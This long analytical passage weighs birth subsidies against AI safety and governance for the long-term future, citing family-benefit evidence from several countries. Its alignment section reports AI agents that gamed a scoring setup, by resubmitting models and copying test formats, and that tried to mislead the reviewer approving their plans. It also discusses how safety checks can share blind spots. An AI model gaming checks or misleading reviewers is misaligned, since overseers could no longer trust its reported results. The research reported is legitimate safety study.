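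A slowdown would help births catch up, but how much depends on the forecast it starts from. Suppose AI development runs at half speed from the start of 2027, so that every remaining year takes two. A date t then becomes

2027 + 2 × (t − 2027)

The April update implies dates of about mid-2029 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2033 (Lifland) for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. If AI development ran at half speed, those dates would become 2032 and 2040, still long before 2052. The panel's 2050 would become 2073, and the chance that the first additional children are 22 before AGI would rise from 57% to 79%. Postponing Lifland's date to 2052 would require running development at about a quarter of its feasible speed for 25 years, and postponing Kokotajlo's would require a tenth.

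A 25-year slowdown is much longer than the one Christiano is asking for. He wants to use the time to put security and governance in place, so that people can stop later, when it matters most. A 25-year slowdown would also have to last through several changes of government and work in every country able to build advanced AI. Lifland and colleagues already worry that China could steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the system itself.

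A slowdown in frontier AI development wouldn't restore the importance that population size once had. Companies could keep running existing systems on more and more chips, so machines could do a growing share of research even if no one built a more capable model. Demand for people would last longest in jobs that society reserves for humans, such as deciding whether to lift the restrictions on AI. A birth policy can't bring about a slowdown, but a successful slowdown would make births more useful, so people who want more births for the sake of progress have a reason to support AI governance.

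AI progress might also slow without anyone choosing to slow it. Sumner considers three futures: AI progress slows dramatically for some reason that is hard to specify, robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs, or superintelligence arrives and changes the world in ways he can't imagine. A larger workforce would clearly keep its value only in the first. In the second, people might still vote and govern, so population size could matter politically long after it stopped mattering economically.

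Sumner leans towards thinking that superintelligence may not be possible soon, but he sees AI as an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can forecast birth rates. People with unlimited entertainment might have fewer children, or they might have more if machines made raising them cheap and pleasant and work no longer filled their days. If births rose by 10% in 2030, the baseline could still shift by much more than that, in either direction, before the first of those children were old enough to have families.

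## Whether the effects last

A permanent 1% rise in population is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. Over a long future, a temporary rise is worth almost nothing. If a 1% rise shrinks steadily to zero over two centuries, and humanity lasts a million years at a roughly constant size, N rises by 0.0001%. That is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.00008%.

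How fast the gain fades hardly matters. If each generation keeps a fraction k of the gain it inherits, the whole effect adds up to

1 ÷ (1 − k)

times the gain in the first generation. That is 2 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.99, while a million years contains more than 30,000 generations. The chance that the gain never fades matters far more. A 1% chance of a permanent gain is worth 100 times as much as the certainty of the two-century one.

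Gains in safety can fade too. A government can repeal an AI law, and a method that controls this year's systems may fail on next year's. Supporters of either cause therefore need some reason to think that what they achieve in the next few decades will still matter in the distant future.

### How a population gain could disappear

A growing population eventually reaches some limit set by land, energy or materials. If it grows by 1% a year, starting 1% larger means reaching the limit about one year sooner. After that, the population is the same size as it would have been, so the whole gain is one additional year at the limit, which is again 0.0001% of a million-year future.

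A shrinking world would have to start growing again before any such limit applied, though one group that kept its high fertility would be enough to restart growth. If the decline never ends, 1% more people now means 1% more people in every later generation. A population gain therefore tends to last in futures with few people and to fade in futures with many. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the decline never ends and 30 billion more people are born, and a 10% chance that humanity recovers and 20 trillion more are born. A 1% gain that lasts only in the first case adds 270 million expected lives to an expected total of about two trillion, an increase of 0.013%.

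A programme that changed the odds of recovery would do far better. On the same figures, raising the chance of recovery from 10% to 10.1% adds about 1% to the expected number of lives. Geruso and Spears's argument is strongest here, since they worry about a decline that nobody stops. But improving those odds requires a lasting change in how many children people want, which a subsidy that brings forward a few million births may not produce.

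People might also choose the population size deliberately. A planner who wanted the greatest total wellbeing would pick the same number whatever the population had been before. But a generation that wanted to protect its own standard of living might forbid further growth, and its limit might depend on how many people were already alive. If births in the 2030s had made the number of people alive by then 1% higher, the population could stay 1% higher for as long as the rule held. For the effect to be permanent, that generation would have to bind all its successors.

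### When the number of minds becomes a decision

A digital mind would need no parents or childhood. Anyone who had the program could run another copy for the price of a computer and electricity, so a country of ten million people with plenty of both could create as many digital minds as a country of a billion. Earlier birth rates would make no lasting difference to N if the largest possible futures are digital and the number of digital minds doesn't depend on how many humans came before.

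Bostrom's estimates support the first condition, since he thought the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10³⁸ digital minds but only 10²³ biological humans. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the digital future would therefore contribute a million times as many expected lives as the certainty of the biological one. A 10% chance leads to the same conclusion, so the argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, which many people distrust. The second condition is less secure because a larger human population might invent digital minds sooner, although that would only be another head start.

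Not everyone will agree that digital minds count. Let H be the number of humans, D the number of digital minds, and c the probability that digital minds have experiences that matter morally as much as ours. The expected number of lives is then

N = H + c × D

and 1% more humans raises N by H/(H + cD) per cent. With 100 digital minds for every human and c at 10%, that is about 0.09%. Whoever controls the AI systems and the computers could change D by far more than 1% in an afternoon. They could run trillions of digital minds or forbid them altogether, so governance would determine N as well as q, the quality of the lives.

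In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that digital minds designed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to fill the space available to them. He notes that people who want a very large population might therefore put the safety of digital minds ahead of human safety, and he leaves readers to judge that implication. Acting on it would be reckless while nobody knows whether such minds would feel anything. Thorstad treats the possibility, likelihood and value of digital lives as open questions and leaves those lives out of his population estimates.

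The doubt about consciousness is hard to resolve because there is no agreed test for it. A computer that perfectly simulated a brain should be conscious if experience depends only on how the brain processes information, but it might feel nothing if experience depends on living tissue. A language model's statement that it is conscious is weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who describe their own feelings. The same statement from an accurate copy of a human brain would be better evidence, since the copy would also have whatever makes people say they are conscious, but it still wouldn't settle the question.

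Mistakes in either direction about whether digital minds can feel could be enormous. If digital minds that felt nothing replaced people, a civilisation of trillions of them might contain no lives that count. If digital minds could suffer and their owners treated them as equipment, the population would be vast and its quality of life might be negative. Digital minds are also difficult to count. Measuring years of experience accounts for a mind that runs ten times as fast as ours, but it doesn't settle whether two identical copies living through the same day count once or twice. These are good reasons to delay creating large numbers of digital minds, and only governance could enforce a delay.

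### Models in which the effect lasts

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction prevents all later generations. His argument assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually repopulate the world. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tested that assumption against three economic models of how many children people have. The paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

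In the social determinants model, family size depends on norms, such as a widespread belief that two children are ideal. Killing half the population doesn't change the norm, so as long as the norm lasts, the population stays at half what it would have been.

The population reliably recovers from a disaster only in the Malthusian model, where the supply of natural resources is fixed. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people can afford more children and the population returns to its old limit.

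The Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates, has no fixed limit on resources. Survivors of a disaster each inherit more machines and buildings, and this extra wealth encourages them to have children. But their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time raising a child. With standard settings, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers if the initial loss is below about 13%. Above that, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. They caution against concluding much more from this result than that such amplification is possible.

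The outcome also depends on what else a disaster destroys. Alexandrie distinguishes a pandemic, which kills people but leaves buildings standing, from an asteroid, which destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages and wealth per person wouldn't change, so in economic models people would have no reason to change how many children they have.

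| Model | After a loss of people alone | After an equal proportional loss of people and capital |
|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Permanent | Permanent |
| Barro–Becker | Partial recovery if small, amplified if large | Permanent |
| Malthusian | Full recovery | Permanent only if natural resources shrink too |

To see what this means for priorities, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about people now alive and have already taken the best opportunities to protect them. The last dollar spent on each risk then saves the same expected share of current lives. Someone who cares about all generations should favour the risks with the highest value of

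share of all lives lost, now and later ÷ share of current lives lost

This ratio is 1 for both extinction (100% ÷ 100%) and the nuclear war (50% ÷ 50%). If the population recovered quickly from the war, its ratio would be close to zero and preventing extinction would deserve its special status. Without recovery, preventing the war is just as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

The assumption about governments is doubtful for AI. With about ten people working on AI safety, the US government has probably not taken the best opportunities to protect even its present citizens. If the last dollar spent on AI risk saves ten times as many expected current lives as the last dollar spent elsewhere, the ratio for AI should be multiplied by ten. It is also hard to pay for protection against only one size of disaster. Better pandemic surveillance, for example, helps against mild outbreaks as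 well as ones that might kill everyone.

The ratio compares ways of preventing deaths, so it can't be used to rank a birth programme directly, but the models are relevant to whether additional births have a lasting effect. If norms determine family size, 1% more people now means 1% more in every generation. If the Barro–Becker model is right and small gains behave like small losses, some of the increase will fade unless capital grows too. Alexandrie and Eden put the world's capital at about $40,000 per person. To prevent this fading, someone would have to provide that amount for each additional person from money that would otherwise have been spent on consumption, and let that person keep the returns.

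They use the same figure to show how large a permanent effect can be. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, or about $45,000 with the capital added. A gift of $100 therefore covers about 0.0022 of a life and its capital, which raises the present population by less than a trillionth. But if that proportional increase lasts through a future of 10²⁴ lives, it adds 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times as many as a published estimate for spending the $100 on biosecurity.

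Alexandrie and Eden present this as an illustration and caution against taking it literally. A future of 10²⁴ lives probably requires settling space or creating digital minds, and people in such a future are unlikely to choose family size as the Barro–Becker model describes. Alexandrie and Eden accept that new ways of reproducing could make the model fail. They also mention that AI could bring back Malthusian limits if machine labour grew until energy or land ran short, which would make the effects of a population loss or gain temporary. Their result shows that humanity might not recover from a terrible war in the next few centuries, and counts against treating extinction as the only disaster that matters. But it is much weaker evidence that a birth in 2030 will affect N in a million years.

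A larger population could also have a lasting effect by settling space sooner. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, each year of delay puts about 0.00000002% of the reachable universe permanently out of range. Settling space ten years sooner would therefore bring a permanent gain of only 0.0000002%. A 1% gain would require settling it 50 million years sooner.

### How AI could make a political choice permanent

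So far, governments and their values have eventually changed. Rulers die, successors want different things, officials reinterpret old rules, and rivals invade. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A ruler could record a set of goals as data, store copies in many places, and compare the copies to catch errors. AI officials that pursued those goals would never retire, and they could test each new version of themselves before putting it in charge. Similar systems could detect plots and replace soldiers who might refuse orders. The result would be lock-in, a state in which values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

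This would still require alignment good enough for the systems to keep their goals as they improved, and either a single dominant power or an agreement that no country could break. Even instructions that are preserved exactly can be ambiguous. An instruction written in 2035 to protect families, for instance, would be hard to apply in a society where a digital mind could make a thousand copies of itself. Nobody has tested whether an institution can survive such changes, so we should treat lock-in lasting millions of years as a serious possibility, not a forecast.

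Even a possibility of lock-in makes governance much more valuable. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a donor named Shivani thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the effects of better institutions will last until civilisation ends. If AI raised that to 10%, the same grants would do 100 times as much good. Lock-in would not increase the value of a birth programme comparably unless the locked-in rules fixed the population according to how many people were alive at the time.

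Lock-in could just as easily preserve bad values. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Open Access paper: On the Prospects of Longtermism* accepts that values could lock in but doubts that they would include concern for distant generations, because people favour themselves and those close to them. It adds that harming others is easier than helping them, so when people try to benefit their own families, the side effects tend to be bad for everyone else. If this is right, the values most likely to lock in are those of whoever holds power, and governance should focus on stopping anyone from locking values in too early.

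But prevention of this kind has to continue. A society that can still change its mind could lock in something terrible later, so stopping one would-be ruler in 2035 may only postpone the problem. An AI law affects the distant future if it shapes who holds power when values become fixed, or if it leads to institutions that continue to prevent this. A law that a government repeals long before then, without its having changed anything else, will have no more lasting effect than a baby bonus that only changes when couples have children.

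### If the danger never ends

Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents David Thorstad's argument that high existential risk usually weakens the case for working to reduce it, because a world that stays so dangerous doesn't have much future to save. The article contrasts this with how people often cite high risk estimates as a reason to do that work.

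Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's study of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money reduces biological risk only this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. *Ethics* published a version of his paper as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024).

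This is a serious objection to ranking AI safety far above malaria nets. It has a different effect on the comparison with births, because continuing danger also reduces the value of additional people. The table assumes a constant population and counts a century only if humanity survives it. Each figure is the resulting rise in V, the expected value of the future:

| Risk of extinction | Permanent 1% rise in population | 1% rise for two centuries | Removing a hundredth of this century's risk |
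|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every century | 1% | 0.36% | 0.25% |
| 1% every century | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 20% this century, 0.1% in every later one | 1% | 0.002% | 0.25% |

A permanent rise in population is worth 1% in every row because it adds the same proportion to every century that humanity reaches. A temporary rise is relatively valuable in a dangerous world because the next two centuries make up over a third of the expected future. If the danger is about to pass, reducing this century's risk is worth about 125 times as much as the temporary rise.

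The case for AI safety over temporary population gains depends on what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Aligned AI might bring this about by defending people against new weapons and detecting accidents early. But new technology may keep creating new dangers, and settling other planets wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile AI that could follow them. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis and says people who call existential risk reduction astronomically important often don't realise how much their view depends on it.

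They needn't be confident in it, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk falls as in the last row and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing a hundredth of this century's risk still raises V by 0.25%, while the temporary rise in population adds only 0.017%, because most of the expected future lies in the safer scenario. Even with a 1% chance of the safer scenario, the figures are 0.25% and 0.12%. The chance can be smaller still if the safe future would hold more people, and *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's paper, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. With a number that large, however, the argument depends on multiplying it by a probability that nobody can estimate.

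*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024) raises a different doubt, arguing that preventing extinction may mostly lead to worlds only slightly better than extinction, not to the enormous futures that make the expected value so high. The last row of the table assumes that a world which narrowly avoids catastrophe is afterwards as safe as any other. If such worlds still face a 20% risk every century, the 0.25% falls to about 0.001%, below even the figure for the temporary rise in population. In that case, a patch that stops one AI system from escaping does little for the distant future unless it also helps people control the next one.

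Keeping risk low would also take cooperation from people who haven't been born yet. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. Each generation would suffer only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe and has little power to monitor or punish selfishness in later generations. AI could help by maintaining safeguards that no later government could switch off. But that would be a form of lock-in, and Thorstad asks what right we have to bind people who had no say in the agreement.

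### How large the saved future would be

Thorstad also objects that estimates of the value of survival often assume the largest population that Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers project far smaller populations. If Geruso and Spears's projection of 20 to 30 billion more births is right, preventing extinction saves much less than Bostrom or MacAskill suppose.

However small N is, a 1% rise in N increases V as much as a 1% rise in p. But a small N has much more room to grow than p does. If the chance of survival is 80%, eliminating all existential risk raises V by only 25%. Increasing the number of future lives from 30 billion to 20 trillion would raise V more than 600-fold. Thorstad concludes that expanding the future population could be orders of magnitude more important than protecting a small one from catastrophe. He doesn't say how to expand it, and he sees little sign that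 existing policies are reversing population decline.

He applies the same objection to a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling the stars within a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars to make extinction in the next thousand years less likely with spending it to provide 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. In his model, reducing extinction risk is better as long as the later risk stays below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes one assumption, so that settlers take a thousand years to fill a planet before crowding drives some of them on to the next, as human migrants might. The later risk then has to stay below about 0.15% per century for reducing extinction risk to be better.

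Digital settlers might not need that thousand years, since they could copy themselves as soon as they had built enough computers. Tarsney's faster expansion would then be plausible again, but only for the kind of mind that AI developers chose to send.

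## What further work can achieve in each field

Governments have spent money for decades trying to raise birth rates, so researchers can study the effects of that spending. Alignment and AI governance have much shorter records, and the catastrophe they are meant to prevent hasn't happened.

### What a payment buys

Births can change for many reasons in the year a government introduces a payment, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. In 1988 Quebec introduced payments of up to C$8,000 for a birth, and in 1997 it ended them. Kevin Milligan's *Subsidizing the Stork* compared births before and after each change, in Quebec and elsewhere in Canada, and among families entitled to different amounts. These comparisons cancel out the effects of a recession that affected all Canadian families alike, or of a change in attitudes across Quebec. The paper found that the payments raised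 births by about a quarter among families who could get the largest amount.

Even a strong effect can be expensive, because the government also pays for births that would have happened anyway. If it pays b for each birth and births rise by a fraction e, each additional birth costs

b × (1 + e) ÷ e

Newer benefits are larger. Poland began paying about $125 a month for second and later children in April 2016 and for first children in July 2019, which comes to $27,000 per child over 18 years (*Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty*, 2024). South Korea's plan for 2027 would give some families 69 million won (about $50,000) by a first child's thirteenth birthday, not counting a savings scheme (The Korea Times, *Gov't unveils 2027 budget plan to support youths at different life stages*, 2026). That figure is for regions with extra support, and much of the money replaces existing benefits.

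| Payment per child | If births rise 5% | If births rise 10% | If births rise 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's largest, C$8,000 | C$168,000 | C$88,000 | C$40,000 |
| Poland, $27,000 | $567,000 | $297,000 | $135,000 |
| South Korea's 2027 plan, $50,000 | $1,050,000 | $550,000 | $250,000 |

These are costs per additional birth, without discounting later payments. Only Quebec's 25% is an estimate of what happened. The other percentages illustrate how quickly the cost rises when few parents respond.

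The table overstates the cost for a government because most of the money moves from taxpayers to parents, who benefit from it. Child benefits also reduce poverty. If each dollar of tax costs the economy 30 cents in lost output, spending $250,000 per additional birth causes a real loss of $75,000. A foundation spending the same amount would give up the full $250,000, since it could have spent the money on something else.

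Parents may also have the same number of children sooner, which raises births for a few years and lowers them later. Polish household surveys up to 2018 suggest that the benefit raised the yearly chance of a birth by 1.5 percentage points overall in the short term. The chance rose among women aged 31 to 40 and fell among women aged 21 to 30. Poland's fertility rate rose from about 1.3 in 2015 to 1.45 in 2017, then fell to about 1.1 in 2024, even though the government was still paying the benefit and had increased it. The rate might have fallen further without the benefit, but the benefit didn't put Poland on a path back to replacement.

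More money does not necessarily raise births. Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility*, point out that unconditional cash might help people have a child they want, or avoid or end a pregnancy they don't want.

Childcare and leave also reduce the cost of children. The economist Oster writes that childcare subsidies and payments for births should in theory have similar effects, since both in effect add to a family's income, though parents may see them differently. In 1990, Austria extended paid leave from one year to two for children born after a cutoff date, which allowed an unusually clean test of leave. Mothers who gave birth after the cutoff had more second children, and some of the difference remained ten years later. This is better evidence of larger families than most studies of cash provide. Women in Norwegian districts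 that expanded childcare early also had more children by their mid-thirties, but Norway now has nearly universal childcare and a fertility rate of about 1.4.

### South Korea's rebound

South Korea is the most encouraging recent case for supporters of birth policy. Births there fell from 438,420 in 2015 to 230,028 in 2023, and have risen since:

| Period | Births | Total fertility rate |
|---|---|---|
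| 2023 | 230,028 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | 238,317 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 254,300 | 0.80 |
| January–September 2026 | 218,896, up 14.3% on a year earlier | 0.90 in the third quarter |

The 2025 figures are from The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and the 2026 figures are from the same newspaper's *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The government's optimistic projection for 2025 had been only 0.75, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*.

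Before the rebound, South Korea had tested generous family support less thoroughly than its total spending suggests, although it was often used as an example of money wasted. Noh (2023), in *S.Korea's public spending on maternity, child care falls short of OECD average*, reports that the annual budget for tackling low birth rates grew from 2.1 trillion won in 2006 to 51.7 trillion in 2022, while fertility kept falling. Much of this money went on housing. The Asia Business Daily's *Goodbye, Low Birthrate Budget* calculates that only about 38% of the 225.4 trillion won spent over 15 years went directly on having and raising children. Even in 2022, South Korea spent 1.56% of GDP on families, against an average of 2.29% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

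The timing suggests that South Korea's newest measures did not start its rise in births. In September 2026, births were higher than a year earlier for the 27th month in a row, so the rise began in July 2024, with babies conceived around October 2023. Lee Sang-lim, a demographer at Seoul National University, notes in Geo News' *South Korea welcomes rare baby bump as population shrinks* (2026) that several of the new programmes only began in early 2024, though he says a decade of earlier policies may have helped. Hong Sok-chul, an economist at the same university, thinks the programmes have been "quite effective".

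Marriage is the most obvious alternative explanation. Nearly all South Korean births are to married couples, and marriages rose by 14.8% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2025 after many couples postponed their weddings during the pandemic. In the OECD study *Korea's Unborn Future*, Pareliussen says the first part of the rebound was a catch-up that will be at least partly temporary. Park Hyun-jung, the official who presented the 2025 figures, said the rise in births could not be tied directly to government policy from the statistics, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur acumula dos años de alza en natalidad* (2026).

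A larger generation of potential mothers explains little of the rise in South Korean births. *Researchers attribute rebound in number of births to more couples* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports an analysis by the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs that separated the effect of having more women from the effect of higher birth rates among them. Births to women in their thirties rose by 10,924 in 2024, and higher birth rates accounted for 96.8% of that. Second children contributed more to the rise than first children, which the researchers had never seen before. They interpret this as a sign that better leave and childcare benefits are beginning to work. They may be right, since newlyweds catching up wouldn't easily explain the second children. But the analysis can't show why women's behaviour changed.

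It also can't show whether families will end up larger. Postponement lowers the fertility rate for a single year, and a standard correction for this is

adjusted rate = total fertility rate ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the number of years by which the average age at birth rises in a year. The average age in South Korea rose by 0.2 years in 2025, to 33.8, so the rate of 0.80 becomes 1.0. If women simply stopped postponing, the published rate could climb from 0.8 to 1.0 without anyone having more children over her life. (The correction is probably a little too large here, because a rising share of second children also raises the average age.) Birth rates by age fit this explanation. Between 2020 and 2025, the annual rate rose by 9.8 births per 1,000 women at ages 35 to 39 and fell by 9.4 at ages 25 to 29.

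Money can change when South Korean couples register their marriages. Marriages fell by 11.7% in September 2026, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range* quotes an official who thinks couples were delaying registration until a new marriage subsidy begins in 2027. Comparing marriages in 2026 and 2027 would therefore greatly overstate the subsidy's effect.

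The rebound probably combines delayed marriages, warmer attitudes to children and some help from policy, though this is my interpretation of the evidence, not a measurement. Local governments spent 3.02 trillion won on childbirth support in 2025, up from 1.11 trillion in 2023, according to *Local governments boost childbirth aid as births increase* (조, 2026). There were about 24,300 more births in 2025 than in 2023. By a crude calculation, if the extra local money had caused all of these additional births, each would have cost 79 million won, or about $57,000. If it caused a quarter of them, each cost about $230,000. National spending would add to these figures.

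Differences between local governments provide a better test of baby bonuses than the national total. From 2000 to 2015, South Korean districts introduced bonuses of different sizes at different times. Comparisons between them suggest that the national fertility rate in 2015 would have been a few per cent lower without the bonuses, a small effect compared with a shortfall of more than half.

Cash payments are much smaller than the earnings mothers lose. Pareliussen finds that South Korean mothers lose about 66% of their earnings in the long run, mainly because many stop working. A woman who would have earned 30 million won a year loses about 20 million, so the 69 million won in the 2027 plan would cover about three and a half years of her loss. The Bank of Korea's scenarios, in The Asia Business Daily's *BOK Report on 'Causes, Impacts, and Measures of Ultra-Low Fertility'*, therefore include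 changes to working life. Raising youth employment to the OECD average would add 0.12 to the fertility rate, and raising the leave parents take from 10.3 weeks to 61.4 would add about 0.1.

Cash may also fail to offset the cost of competition over schooling, because parents can spend the extra money on more tutoring. The Korea Times' *Korea's birthrate could have been 28% higher without private education competition* (2026) takes its headline figure from a model in which parents care how their children rank against others. A 28% increase on the 2025 rate would bring fertility to about 1.0. A commentary on interest.co.nz estimates that a full package of housing, childcare, leave and reforms to make work and family life more equal could bring it to 1.2. All these figures come from scenarios or models, and even at 1.2 each generation would be little more than half the size of the last. The government's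 new five-year strategy, described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee shifts focus from birthrate to quality of life*, sets no fertility target, whereas earlier governments had aimed for 1.0 and 1.5.

### Hungary, and what coercion did

Hungary has tried harder than almost any other country to raise births with money. It offers housing grants, loans that the state writes off when a couple has enough children, and lifelong income tax exemptions for many mothers. The government has estimated that it spends around 5% of GDP on families, though definitions of family spending vary. Fertility rose from about 1.25 children per woman in 2011 to about 1.6 in 2021, which supporters took as proof that the policy worked. It then fell to just under 1.4 in 2024 and to about 1.3 in 2025.

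Births would rise and then fall if couples had brought them forward to qualify for loans and grants. The same pattern would appear if inflation and higher interest rates after 2021 had put people off having children. Neighbouring countries had similar declines, so the fall doesn't settle whether the benefits worked, and neither did the earlier rise. But an estimate of the cost per additional birth made in 2021 would have been far lower than one made now.

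Coercion has produced faster changes and terrible harm. Romania banned most abortions in 1966 and restricted contraception. Its fertility rate rose from about 1.9 to 3.7 in a year, then fell back towards 2 by the early 1980s as people found ways round the law. About 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the ban ended in 1989, and many unwanted children grew up in brutal state orphanages.

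Spears and Geruso say that coercive policies, whether for or against births, typically wreck people's lives and their trust in government, and that it is far from clear how much they ultimately change fertility. South Korea's history supports their doubt. Its fertility rate fell from 4.5 in 1970 to 2.1 in 1983, and people long credited official family planning campaigns for the drop. According to Pareliussen, researchers increasingly think the campaigns mostly gave families the birth control they already wanted. A funder of birth policy should weigh the risk that a future government turns to force, even though that risk won't appear in any budget.

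### What alignment research has shown

The most striking recent result is about speed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out largely at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in other language models. The faults included deception, flattering users, inventing facts and following instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document.

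Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way of training the faulty model, run the training for about half an hour on one chip and look at the score. It could then build on its own results and those of the other agents. Three to five tests measured each fault, and the score for a test was

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

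The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single test.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which experienced safety researchers had proposed a method, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each agent, this cost about $130 in model use, compared with $1,200 for a researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, which could learn from their results and submit the best of about 150 attempts,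 while the researchers got one try each.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This experiment is closer to the worrying case, in which less capable systems have to make more capable ones safe. But the capability gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was small, about two points on an index where the strongest models score in the 150s and 160s, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

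Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The study's reported results include none of the methods that cheated. However, the monitor that searched for cheating also relied on AI. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, and the same model powered the agents in the main experiments, so it might overlook a trick for the same reason an agent treated it as acceptable.

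The study is limited evidence about superintelligence because it covers faults that researchers can already describe and measure. A fault that appears only after days of independent work, like the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, would be much harder to find with half an hour of training and a fixed set of tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how companies make their models more capable.

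*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a deeper reason for doubt. The paper is mainly about judging whether a new system is safe to use. Researchers cannot check this directly, because they would have to give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it did. They have to infer safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. If people train AI agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching.

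They also worry that pieces of evidence may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five checks each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the checks are independent, all five will pass one dangerous system in 100,000. If they share a blind spot that affects 5% of dangerous systems, all five will pass at least one in 20. An AI workforce of near-identical copies could produce a great deal of evidence with this weakness, and the evidence would look more convincing as it accumulated.

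The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about problems without them. Together the papers suggest that very little money can now buy quick progress on known faults. Progress is lacking in finding unknown faults and in deciding how much a good test result proves, and it is much less clear that agents can help with either.

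### Laws and promises

The European Union has the strongest binding powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, test it, order its developer to reduce its risks, and take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Illinois has a law that makes outside audits mandatory.

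The White House accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could comply while it was convenient, then stop just before a release where an audit mattered most.

Laws aren't automatically more effective. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If it thought the chance of a maximum fine was 10%, the expected penalty would be $150 million, and it might reasonably prefer that risk to a long delay. The power to withdraw a model from the European market is a much stronger threat, provided that the Commission has enough staff to find a problem and is willing to act on it.

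There is little public evidence so far that any of these measures has made a developer act more safely than it would have anyway. The EU's enforcement powers and the accord are only months old. In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code that developers could follow to show they were obeying the new law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The prospect of enforcement probably encouraged some companies to sign, but those that already published safety policies had little to lose by signing.

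Better evidence would be a release that a developer delayed after an audit, or a safeguard that it added in Europe but not elsewhere. Researchers could also compare companies just above and below the threshold at which a law applies, much as Milligan compared families entitled to different payments. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so such comparisons will never be as precise as those based on thousands of births. A law may also make companies write more documents without making their models safer.

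### How much each field spends

Far more money goes to family benefits than to AI safety. Going by Noh's figures, South Korea's family budget in 2022 was about 36 trillion won, or $26 billion. Employing everyone working on AI safety and governance worldwide in 2025 would cost about $330 million a year, at $300,000 a person. South Korea's family budget alone was around 80 times that amount.

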